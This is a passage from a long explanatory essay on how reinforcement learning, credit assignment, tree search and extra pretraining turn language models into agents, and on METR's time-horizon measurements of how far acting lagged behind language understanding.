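| The same, then reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The fourth row is perhaps surprising, because fine-tuning alone brought the base model to R1-Zero's level in mathematics. But three quarters of those 800,000 examples were correct answers written by the model in the third row, which had already been through reinforcement learning. The smaller set of examples also came from a model trained by reinforcement learning, R1-Zero, with some rewriting. Reinforcement learning found the successful ways of reasoning, and fine-tuning could then pass them on to a fresh copy of the base model.

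R1 was still not much of an agent. Nearly all its fine-tuning examples were a single question and answer, and it couldn't use tools such as a search engine. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, it scored 49.2%, against 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. DeepSeek explains that it did little reinforcement learning on software tasks because checking each attempt took so long.

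### One reward after a hundred actions

R1-Zero wrote one text and received one reward, whereas an agent acts many times and usually learns only at the end whether it succeeded. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes a software-repair setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Some agents' attempts run to more than a hundred turns.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of these actions deserve the reward. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an agent enters the wrong travel date on turn 3 and does everything else sensibly, training discourages the 60 sensible actions as much as the mistake. Sensible actions also occur in successful attempts, so this evens out, but only over a great many attempts. Suppose one choice leads to success 55% of the time and another 45%. Identifying the better one with 95% confidence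 takes about 134 attempts with each. If the gap is one percentage point, it takes about 13,500.

Agents on long tasks still typically get feedback only from the final outcome, according to *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026). Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit published between January 2024 and July 2026. One option is a trained critic, like those that Gao, Jiang and their colleagues used. One reason to avoid critics for long reasoning, given in *DeepSeek-R1*, is that the model may later retract what it has written, so an unfinished answer is a poor guide to the final result.

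Other methods assign credit after the attempt is over. If an agent takes an action 30% of the time in a given situation, but 45% of the time in attempts that succeed, then by Bayes' rule the action makes success 1.5 times as likely. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses an extra run of the language model to estimate how much each step of a finished attempt contributed. *GraphHCA* (2026) shows that the extra run is unnecessary when every action has a fixed result and the task ends at a goal, because the ratio between the two frequencies can then be calculated from a single number for each state.

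Records alone may not show whether an action helps. Zhang gives a proof that amounts to this example. A log shows that a technician restarted a database on half of all days, and that it worked properly every day. Perhaps the technician could tell when the database needed a restart, and it would have failed on those days without one. Or perhaps it never needed a restart, and one would have broken it on the other days. The log is the same whether restarting helps on average, as in the first case, or does harm, as in the second. To tell which is true, one has to go back to the same situation and try the other action.

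### Tree search as a way to gather training data

Tree search does this systematically. In *AT2PO* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes several complete attempts at a question. The program then returns to the turns where the model's predictions were least certain and has the agent continue differently from there. Starting with four attempts and adding two branches in each of three rounds gives ten finished attempts. A branch starts about halfway through an attempt on average, so the ten take about as much computation as seven separate attempts.

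The program scores the finished attempts and passes the scores back through the tree. A search query whose continuations mostly end in a right answer gets more credit than one whose continuations mostly do not. Zong and colleagues tested this method on seven sets of questions that the agent answered by searching a collection of documents. The method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 1.84 points on average.

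*DeepSearch* uses a similar idea for mathematics. During training, it searches only on problems that the model solves less than a quarter of the time, and it stores the solutions it finds to avoid searching for them again. If the search finds no solution, training makes the model's most confident wrong answer less likely. This brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters to an average of 62.95% on several mathematics tests, using less than a fifth of the computing time that longer training took. DeepSearch doesn't need the separate value model that DeepSeek had struggled to train, because it checks finished answers and passes the results back to the earlier steps that led to them.

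Trying another action still leaves a lot of noise, because the rest of the attempt may go differently by chance. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this noise. A language model's choice of token depends on its probabilities and on random numbers drawn by the program. Surio and colleagues save these numbers, change one decision, and run the rest of the attempt with the same numbers. If the decision didn't matter, the two attempts will usually continue in the same way and end with the same result, so a difference in results is probably due to the decision.

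With fresh random numbers, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many reruns. With shared ones, it takes only about twice as many, as long as the worse choice rarely wins by luck. In Surio and colleagues' experiments, the share of decisions that got credit with the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%. They also compared several methods on the same seven sets of questions, using models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters:

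| Method | Correct, 3B model | Correct, 7B model | Text generated in training, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, same credit for every action | 37.4% | 42.0% | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice as much text | 38.1% | 42.7% | 2.0 |
| Tree search, from Zong and colleagues | 41.0% | 44.8% | 1.0 |
| Reruns with fresh random numbers | 40.3% | 44.3% | 1.7 |
| Reruns with the same random numbers | 42.7% | 46.5% | 1.7 |

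Better credit assignment helped much more than extra attempts. But these agents could search a fixed collection of documents at most four times per question. The method requires tools that give the same result each time, or at least saved results. On a live website, the last seat might be sold between the first attempt and the rerun. It isn't clear how much of the gain would remain in an attempt with 64 turns, where credit assignment is a more serious problem.

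### A proof that a network can learn to search

In all these methods, a program outside the model runs the search. Reinforcement learning can also teach the model to search by itself. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simple case in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*.

The agent explores a branching maze that it can't see in advance. Each junction has *k* paths leading down, and one of the dead ends contains the goal. At every step the agent learns where it is and whether that place is a junction, an ordinary dead end or the goal. It can then take one of the *k* paths down or go back up. The attempt fails if the agent makes an illegal move, such as taking a path it has already tried. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that.

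A reliable strategy is depth-first search, which follows a path to its end, backs up to the last junction with an untried path, and follows that one. Yang and colleagues first show that a small transformer can do this with two attention heads, the parts of the network that look things up in earlier text. One head looks up which paths the agent has already tried at a junction and makes the agent less likely to take them again. The other makes the agent more likely to back up at a dead end and to take a path down at a junction. Once the agent has tried every path at a junction, the first head has made them all less likely, so backing up becomes the most likely action.

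They then prove that reinforcement learning can produce these heads without any examples of search. The network starts with all its weights at zero, so it initially moves at random. With three paths per junction, it finds the goal in a maze one level deep about 28% of the time, which gives it many successes to learn from. In a maze four levels deep, its chance of walking straight to the goal is only 0.4%.

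Training therefore begins with mazes one level deep, until the agent almost always succeeds. By then it has learned to leave a dead end and avoid paths it has tried, but it doesn't reliably go back up from a lower junction after trying every path there. In deeper mazes, it succeeds only if it happens to choose the right branch on the way down, so its success rate falls by roughly a factor of *k* with each extra level. A second stage, on mazes two levels deep, teaches it to back out of such a junction. After that, the agent almost always succeeds in deeper mazes too, up to any depth fixed in advance.

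The agent needs no training on the deeper mazes, but it must become extremely reliable on the shallow ones because a deep maze gives it many more chances to make a mistake. The proof's bound on training time grows as *k* to the power of the greatest depth, where *k* is the number of paths. With three paths, this factor is 81 for four levels and 59,049 for ten. In a simulation with three paths, Yang and colleagues trained the network for 1,000 steps on the first stage and 49,600 on the second. Tests on mazes up to four levels deep broadly agreed with the theory.

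They also studied mazes where the goal is more likely to be at the end of some paths than others. If a late reward counts for slightly less than an early one, the best strategy is to try the likelier paths first. The network learned to do this in simulations. The prior plays the same role in AlphaZero's search.

### What the proof leaves out

Unlike a text predictor, the network in the proof starts with no knowledge. The researchers also decided which part of the input each head could read, gave every place in the maze a distinct code, and kept some weights fixed during the second stage. A language model would have to learn to recognise that two differently worded web pages are the same page, and what it had already learned might help or interfere.

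The maze is also much easier than most tasks. The agent chooses from a short, fixed list of actions, is told when it has reached a dead end, and can always go back. An agent fixing a program may work for an hour before finding out that its approach is hopeless, and an agent that has sent an email can't take it back. Depth-first search also has no value function to estimate how promising a path is, so in a maze with 59,049 dead ends it would visit about half of them on average before finding the goal.

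Even so, the result matters for Kokotajlo's 2020 choice between retraining and search. In Tree of Thoughts and similar systems, an outside program records which branches the model has tried and determines when to go back. In Yang and colleagues' network, the trained weights do both, and the scaffold only carries out each move and returns the result. A written chain of reasoning shares some of the maze's conditions, because a model that drops a bad idea loses only the tokens spent on it and can still read its earlier attempts. When R1-Zero stops, checks and tries something else, it could be doing a looser form of this search, although nobody has shown that it uses the same mechanism.

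## Does retraining create the skill or bring out what prediction taught?

Reinforcement learning greatly improved how well DeepSeek's base model solved mathematics problems, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. One explanation is that the base model could already solve many of these problems but rarely did. If a text predictor also has the skills an agent needs but rarely uses them, turning it into an agent is fairly easy, as Kokotajlo claimed in 2020. But if retraining has to create those skills, making an agent is separate work, as the sceptic thought.

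### What a base model can reach in many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their retrained versions many attempts at the same problems. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@k at large *k* therefore shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 shows how reliably it solves them. If reinforcement learning taught new skills, the retrained model should stay ahead of the original model as *k* grows.

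Yue and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics problems. The retrained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

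Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 100% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate rises from 5% to 50%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the retrained model will solve only the first.

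Yue and colleagues also tested a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from the much larger R1. That model still scored well above its base model even at large *k*, so the measure can detect a new skill when a model learns one from a stronger teacher.

Lucky guesses weaken the inference. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for luck, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. On school mathematics, 24 of 25 problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On AIME, 5 of 6 did, leaving out one unclear case. Luck probably doesn't explain the main result, but six problems is a very small sample. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by luck, showed the same pattern, but those experiments started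 from models that had already had some post-training.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar check on 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But in the same study, 2,000 more training steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that better formatting couldn't explain.

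The result can also depend on the model. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a base model with 7 billion parameters overtook its retrained version on AIME, but a base model with 32 billion parameters never did. Yue and colleagues had seen a base model overtake a different retrained model with 32 billion parameters.

### Changing only how the model chooses its words

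Pass@k counts a success even if the model cannot identify which of its 256 answers is right. An agent usually has to act on one answer, so this is a serious limitation. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get a good answer from a base model without retraining it or telling it which answers were right.

Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of every complete answer to a power (they used 4) and samples from the result, which favours answers that were already likely. Low-temperature sampling, a common shortcut, does this one token at a time and can favour different answers. For example, a model might start with A 40% of the time and then always continue in the same way. The other 60% of the time, it starts with B and then picks one of three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer starting with B has a probability of 20%. Squaring the probabilities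 of complete answers gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a total of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely start. Squaring the probabilities of the first token gives A 0.16 and B 0.36, which makes B even more likely than before. Power sampling takes account of where a first step leads, a little like tree search.

Nobody can list all possible answers, so the program approximates this. It repeatedly picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as writing one answer. For the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results were:

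| Method | Competition mathematics | Short programs | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning in mathematics and did better than reinforcement learning on programming, which the training hadn't covered. But low-temperature sampling, which needs no extra compute, recovered two thirds of the gain in mathematics, so some of what looks like learned reasoning comes just from avoiding unlikely words.

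The method did much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on AIME with Qwen3-4B-Base and a larger model, and found no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. Even on the easier competition problems that Karan and Du used, it gave the smaller model only 18% of the gain that reinforcement learning did. The baseline in this study already used a fairly low temperature, which explains some of the difference from Karan and Du's results. A model's more likely answers are often better on problems it can manage, but on problems it usually fails, its most likely answer is probably wrong, and making that answer more likely doesn't help.

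### Borrowing one word in twenty-five

Zhang, Lu and colleagues then combined the base model with its retrained version. At each step, the program compared the two models' most likely next tokens. It used the retrained model's token if they differed, and otherwise let the base model continue as usual. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times per answer.

| How the answer was written | AIME problems right on one attempt |
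|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own top choice wherever the two disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model with the retrained model's choices | 18.4% |
| Retrained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. A third of the gain came from one word, "Alright", which the retrained model usually opened with. But imitating its other visible habits failed. When a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait" at certain points, its score fell to 4.5%.

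The base model could therefore write nearly all of a better solution, but it couldn't choose well where the solution might go more than one way. This supports the latent view for most of the steps, though not for the judgement that connects them. The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the retrained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the retrained model probably isn't due to chance, though its lead over the base model could be. A model seems able to gain better judgement without losing as much variety as it usually does in reinforcement learning.

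### When training adds something new

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains one way that variety is lost. A correct approach that the model rarely uses will be missing from most groups of 16 answers, and rewarding other answers may then lower its probability. In groups of 512, even an approach with a probability of 1% will be missing from only 0.6% of groups. If training raises the probability of success on every problem, the formula for pass@*k* implies that the retrained model stays ahead of the original at every *k*.

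The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from ProRL, an earlier project on prolonged reinforcement learning. The model's progress had levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 answers per question eventually lowered its mathematics scores, but with 512 the scores kept rising. So some of the apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from how people have run it. Yue and colleagues had found that using 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped only slightly. A higher average score also doesn't prove that a model has a new skill, since the model could be using old skills more reliably.

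Researchers can't easily tell which skills are new when they don't know exactly what text a model was pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. The pretraining data included only problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, so lucky guesses were very unlikely to pass.

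Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems with 2 to 10 operations but never raised their pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 only if the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model, with 11 to 14 operations. The models then improved even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. So training could teach a model to combine known steps into solutions longer than any it had seen.

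But the model had to know the steps already. In another experiment, the researchers changed the setting of the stories, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When simple problems in the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. When they made up 1%, it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations.

This reconciles much of the conflicting evidence. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which pretraining data cover heavily, so retraining had less to add. The experiment on arithmetic stories is very well controlled, but its models have 100 million parameters and were trained only on those stories. It doesn't measure how much of an agent's work resembles the
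problems that pretraining covers well.

### The same question over many steps

Almost all of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in one go. In a long task, small improvements in judgement compound until there is almost no difference between bringing out a latent skill and creating a new one. Suppose a base model makes each decision correctly 80% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It would complete a task with 20 decisions in 1.2% of attempts, so 256 attempts would very likely include a success. With 100 decisions, it would succeed about once in five billion attempts. If retraining raises its accuracy to 99% per decision, it would complete the longer task 37% of the time.

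Retraining has only strengthened a choice that the base model already favoured at each step, but over the whole task the result is something the base model would never do in practice. Kokotajlo could fairly say that retraining brought out a latent skill, and the sceptic that the predictor had no such skill.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for such an effect in agents that answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first identify the director. The starting model, which had already had some post-training, solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts, and 81 after reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, in contrast to the results from mathematics.

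The evidence that retraining created new skill is thin. The retrained agent solved five questions that the starting model had failed, and failed one that the starting model had solved. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't include, it gained three and lost three, so changes of about this size can happen without any real improvement. Also, if the starting model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it will still fail all 64 attempts about half the time. The agent's success rate on a single attempt fell from 36.3% to 33.5%, even though training rewarded single-attempt success. Zhai and colleagues themselves describe the change as a reweighting of strategies the model already had.

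The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing. A version trained on 200 expert records for the same questions solved only 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned one never did, and the reverse happened only once. Fine-tuning cut the different search sequences the agent tried from about 40 per question to 15. It doesn't always narrow a model this way, since fine-tuning on R1's answers widened what another model could do. The expert records here came from notes on which paragraphs held the answer, so they may have taught the agent one narrow routine.

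Reinforcement learning also changes how agents work. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compares 100 attempts by a fine-tuned agent with 100 by the same agent after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the agent chose specialised tools and checked its own changes more often, and it recovered better from failed commands. Recovery remained its weakest skill, and the researchers suspect that it may need dedicated training data. Qin and colleagues also found that recovery showed one of the largest gaps between base models and their post-trained versions.

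### Seventy-eight examples or 300 billion tokens

If prediction has already taught a model agency, a few good examples might be enough to bring it out. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the model GLM-4.5 on 78 records of GPT-5 working with doctoral students on software and research projects. The model's score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part projects, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning the original model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised the score only to 47.8%.

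But GLM-4.5 was already an agent before it was trained on the 78 records, because its developers had included agent records in its mid-training and then post-trained it. The 78 records may also have suited this benchmark unusually well, since the paper's sample query, a five-part project to build the board game Gomoku, closely matches one of the ten test projects. On seven other tests of tool use and programming, the model's average score rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. The study shows that a little data can greatly change how an existing agent behaves on familiar work, but not that 78 examples are enough to turn a base model into an agent.

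Su, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) took nearly the opposite approach. They argue that a general-purpose base model has too much to learn during fine-tuning, because it must learn how agents behave while also learning to match expert demonstrations. So before fine-tuning, they trained a Qwen3 base model on about 300 billion more tokens, roughly 90,000 times as much text as the 78 records contain. They call this agentic continual pretraining.

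To produce so much text cheaply, the researchers had language models invent questions and write a plan and a first action for each, without running any tools. They also took records of attempts and added other options the agent could have considered at each step. After fine-tuning, AgentFounder-30B scored 39.9% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 26.4% for GLM-4.5. These models differ in many other ways, so the scores don't show that an agent needs 300 billion extra tokens.

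The extra stage used the same next-token loss as ordinary pretraining, so any skills it built that the base model lacked came from prediction. On this account, the original training text had too few examples of planning and acting.

### Learning what commands return

An agent can also learn from predicting the results of its own actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a coding agent reads the output of every command but trains only on the words it wrote itself. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, added a second loss for predicting the output:

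total loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.05 × output prediction loss

This needs no extra attempts, and even a failed attempt teaches the model something about how the computer responds. The starting models appear to be post-trained versions of Qwen3. Their success rates on a single attempt were:

| Model and tasks | Before training | Reinforcement learning | With output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
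| Qwen3-8B, tasks like those in training | 34.2% | 54.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TerminalBench 2.0 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, tasks like those in training | 35.3% | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, TerminalBench 2.0 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

The gains on TerminalBench, a harder public test, are large in relative terms but come from few successes. The smaller model went from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts.

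Shrivastava and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the output of commands that a stronger model had run. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed these predictions, though the models completed many more tasks. This fits the view that retraining brings out what prediction taught, since the models seem to have learned to make better use of what they already knew about computers. Adding output prediction to the training cut the larger model's prediction loss from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and the model also completed more tasks. Its earlier training had evidently left gaps in its world model that limited how well it acted.

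This seems to conflict with the finding in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that predicting command outputs lowered a model's score. The weight of the extra loss may explain the difference. Shrivastava and colleagues found that weights between 0.01 and 0.05 worked well, but at 0.2 an agent could start running useless commands because their output was easy to predict. Their agents also learned from the results of their own commands, which no existing text can contain before the agent acts. In some settings, predicting those results improved the agents even without feedback on whether they had succeeded.

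## How much harder was acting than understanding language?

We can see how far acting lagged behind understanding by comparing when models could read and answer questions about as well as people with when they could finish jobs that take a person minutes, hours or days.

### The dates

Models caught up with people early on reading tests. In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a collection of reading and reasoning tests, against 89.8 for people, although Microsoft had trained it separately for each kind of question. In March 2023, GPT-4 got 86.4% on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates that specialists answering in their own fields would get about 90%, and reports that ordinary people paid to take the test got 35%. March 2023 is therefore a reasonable date for when models reached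 humanlike comprehension.

For acting, the best yardstick is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a task, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

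The first five horizons in the table below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after Cotra joined METR.

| Released | Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
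| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

When GPT-4 came within a few points of specialists on the exam, it had only an even chance of completing tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. Models reached an even chance on hour-long tasks almost two years after GPT-4, and on half-day tasks three years after it.

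The gap also existed within a single model. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, post-training barely changed the model's average score on a set of exams, from 73.7% to 74.0%. But in METR's 2024 test, post-training raised the share of agent tasks completed from 5% to 30%.

### How far to trust the horizons

Estimates of longer time horizons are less reliable. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The results also depend more on choices in the analysis as models finish most of the tasks. METR (2026) found a mistake in its curve-fitting, and correcting it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table's figure for Opus 4.5 predates that correction.

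The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, all the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

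In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Most of the human times in the new set are estimates too, but the increase from 3.5 minutes to 40 hours, nearly 700 times in under four years, is far too large to be explained by errors in these estimates.

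The "GPT-6" imagined in 2020 was a bare predictor wrapped in tree search, whereas OpenAI's actual GPT-6 is heavily post-trained, and people run it in ordinary agent scaffolds. Its work-week time horizon therefore doesn't test the sceptic's prediction.

The figures also apply mainly to software, machine learning and security. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models' vision is poor. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to make coffee in a real kitchen, its horizon was about two minutes. Acting therefore lagged language by about two years for hour-long programming tasks and well over three years for week-long ones, and it still lags for some physical work.

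### Why long tasks are hard in their own right

Exams mostly test one step at a time, whereas errors compound over a long task. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and can't recover, half of its attempts have failed by step 69 and 63% by step 100.

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises that to 693 steps. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would hardly show on an exam, but it lets the agent do tasks ten times as long. Acting may therefore have lagged behind understanding partly because errors accumulate over many steps. A model could understand nearly everything it reads and still be useless for a day's work, then become useful after a small gain in accuracy.

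Sinha and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a running-total task that isolated execution by giving the models both the plan and every number they needed. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than small ones, even when the small ones got the first step right almost every time. When asked to do many steps in a single reply, large models that answered straight away managed only a handful, while GPT-5, which reasons first, managed more than 1,000. Carrying out a known plan for a long time is evidently a separate difficulty, and ordinary language tests don't measure it.

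Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found the same pattern in METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon *h* is now a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Higher reliability requires much shorter tasks. With a half-life of 12 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 3.9-hour tasks, 90% on 1.8-hour tasks, and 99% on tasks of about ten minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon METR first put at 59 minutes, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

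### Why errors don't simply add up

The calculation assumes that any mistake makes the task fail, but an agent can notice a mistake and fix it. If it fixes nine out of ten, an error rate of 1% has the same effect as one of 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, lists the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main causes of their growth, along with greater reliability, better reasoning and better use of tools. Ord noted that the success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly with task length than it would with a constant half-life, possibly because people are better at correcting themselves.

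The half-life model fits later evidence less well than it fit Ord's original data. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans half an hour are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take about two minutes. With a half-life of 30 minutes, success should drop from 95% to 50% over that range. Fithian concludes that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked.

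METR had GPT-5 attempt each task repeatedly. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around the horizon METR first measured for GPT-5, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have ended the same way on only about 3% of them (2 × ½⁶). There were particular tasks GPT-5 couldn't do, so random slips can't be the main reason it failed.

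Average success can still fall with task length much as Ord found. Suppose each hour of work has a fixed chance of including something the agent can't do at all. Longer tasks are then more likely to include such an obstacle, so average success declines exponentially, but running the agent again doesn't help. More care and checking can reduce random slips, but an agent that lacks a skill has to learn it.

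People also fail at long tasks, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect to match them. A fixed 50% threshold ignores this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. The faster growth is partly a result of how the measure is defined, because the length at which the two reliability curves cross moves towards infinity as the model's reliability starts to fall off no faster than a person's.

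### The sceptic's list, six years later

The sceptic of 2020 expected four things to remain difficult for AI after it could understand language: finding new sets of actions, learning cumulatively, planning over very long periods, and managing its own thinking.

Finding *new actions* turned out to be much easier than expected when the actions are text. An agent in METR's tests has a command line instead of a fixed list of moves, and if no command does what it needs, it can write a program that does. This gives it an enormous and changing set of actions, which the language model handles like any other text. The sceptic also worried about continuous actions, such as movements, and that worry has proved more accurate. Agents have very short horizons for making coffee and for working from a screen, where they have to see where things are and act on them.

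*Memory and learning on the job* improved later. The sceptic pictured an agent that was articulate but couldn't remember its earlier work, and for years that was a fair description. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests this by having models play the same board game ten times and measuring whether they get better. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially. But ten games provide little experience compared with a year in a job. METR's time horizon also hardly reflects the knowledge an employee accumulates, because its human testers are new to each task. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire could do in two hours, not what someone who already knew the project could do.

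Evidence on *very long plans* runs out at about a week. METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task, and completing a week-long task is a real achievement. But the sceptic was thinking of goals pursued over decades. Thirty years of full-time work is about 60,000 hours, or 1,500 work weeks. Getting there from one week would take between ten and eleven more doublings, or a little over three years at 3.6 months each. Nobody could run a test that long, though, and a thirty-year plan would also have to work despite changes in the world that no set of software tasks includes. Today's agents mostly don't work through millions of small steps in advance. They make a rough plan, act, look at the result and plan again, as people do.

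*Managing one's own thinking* has had the most mixed results. The sceptic saw no progress on this in 2020, but reasoning models such as R1 now check their work and drop approaches without being told when. There has been less progress on choosing which problems deserve the effort. In its November tests, METR asked models to design evaluations of AI that it could use in its own research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is or how fast it is closing.

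### Real research work

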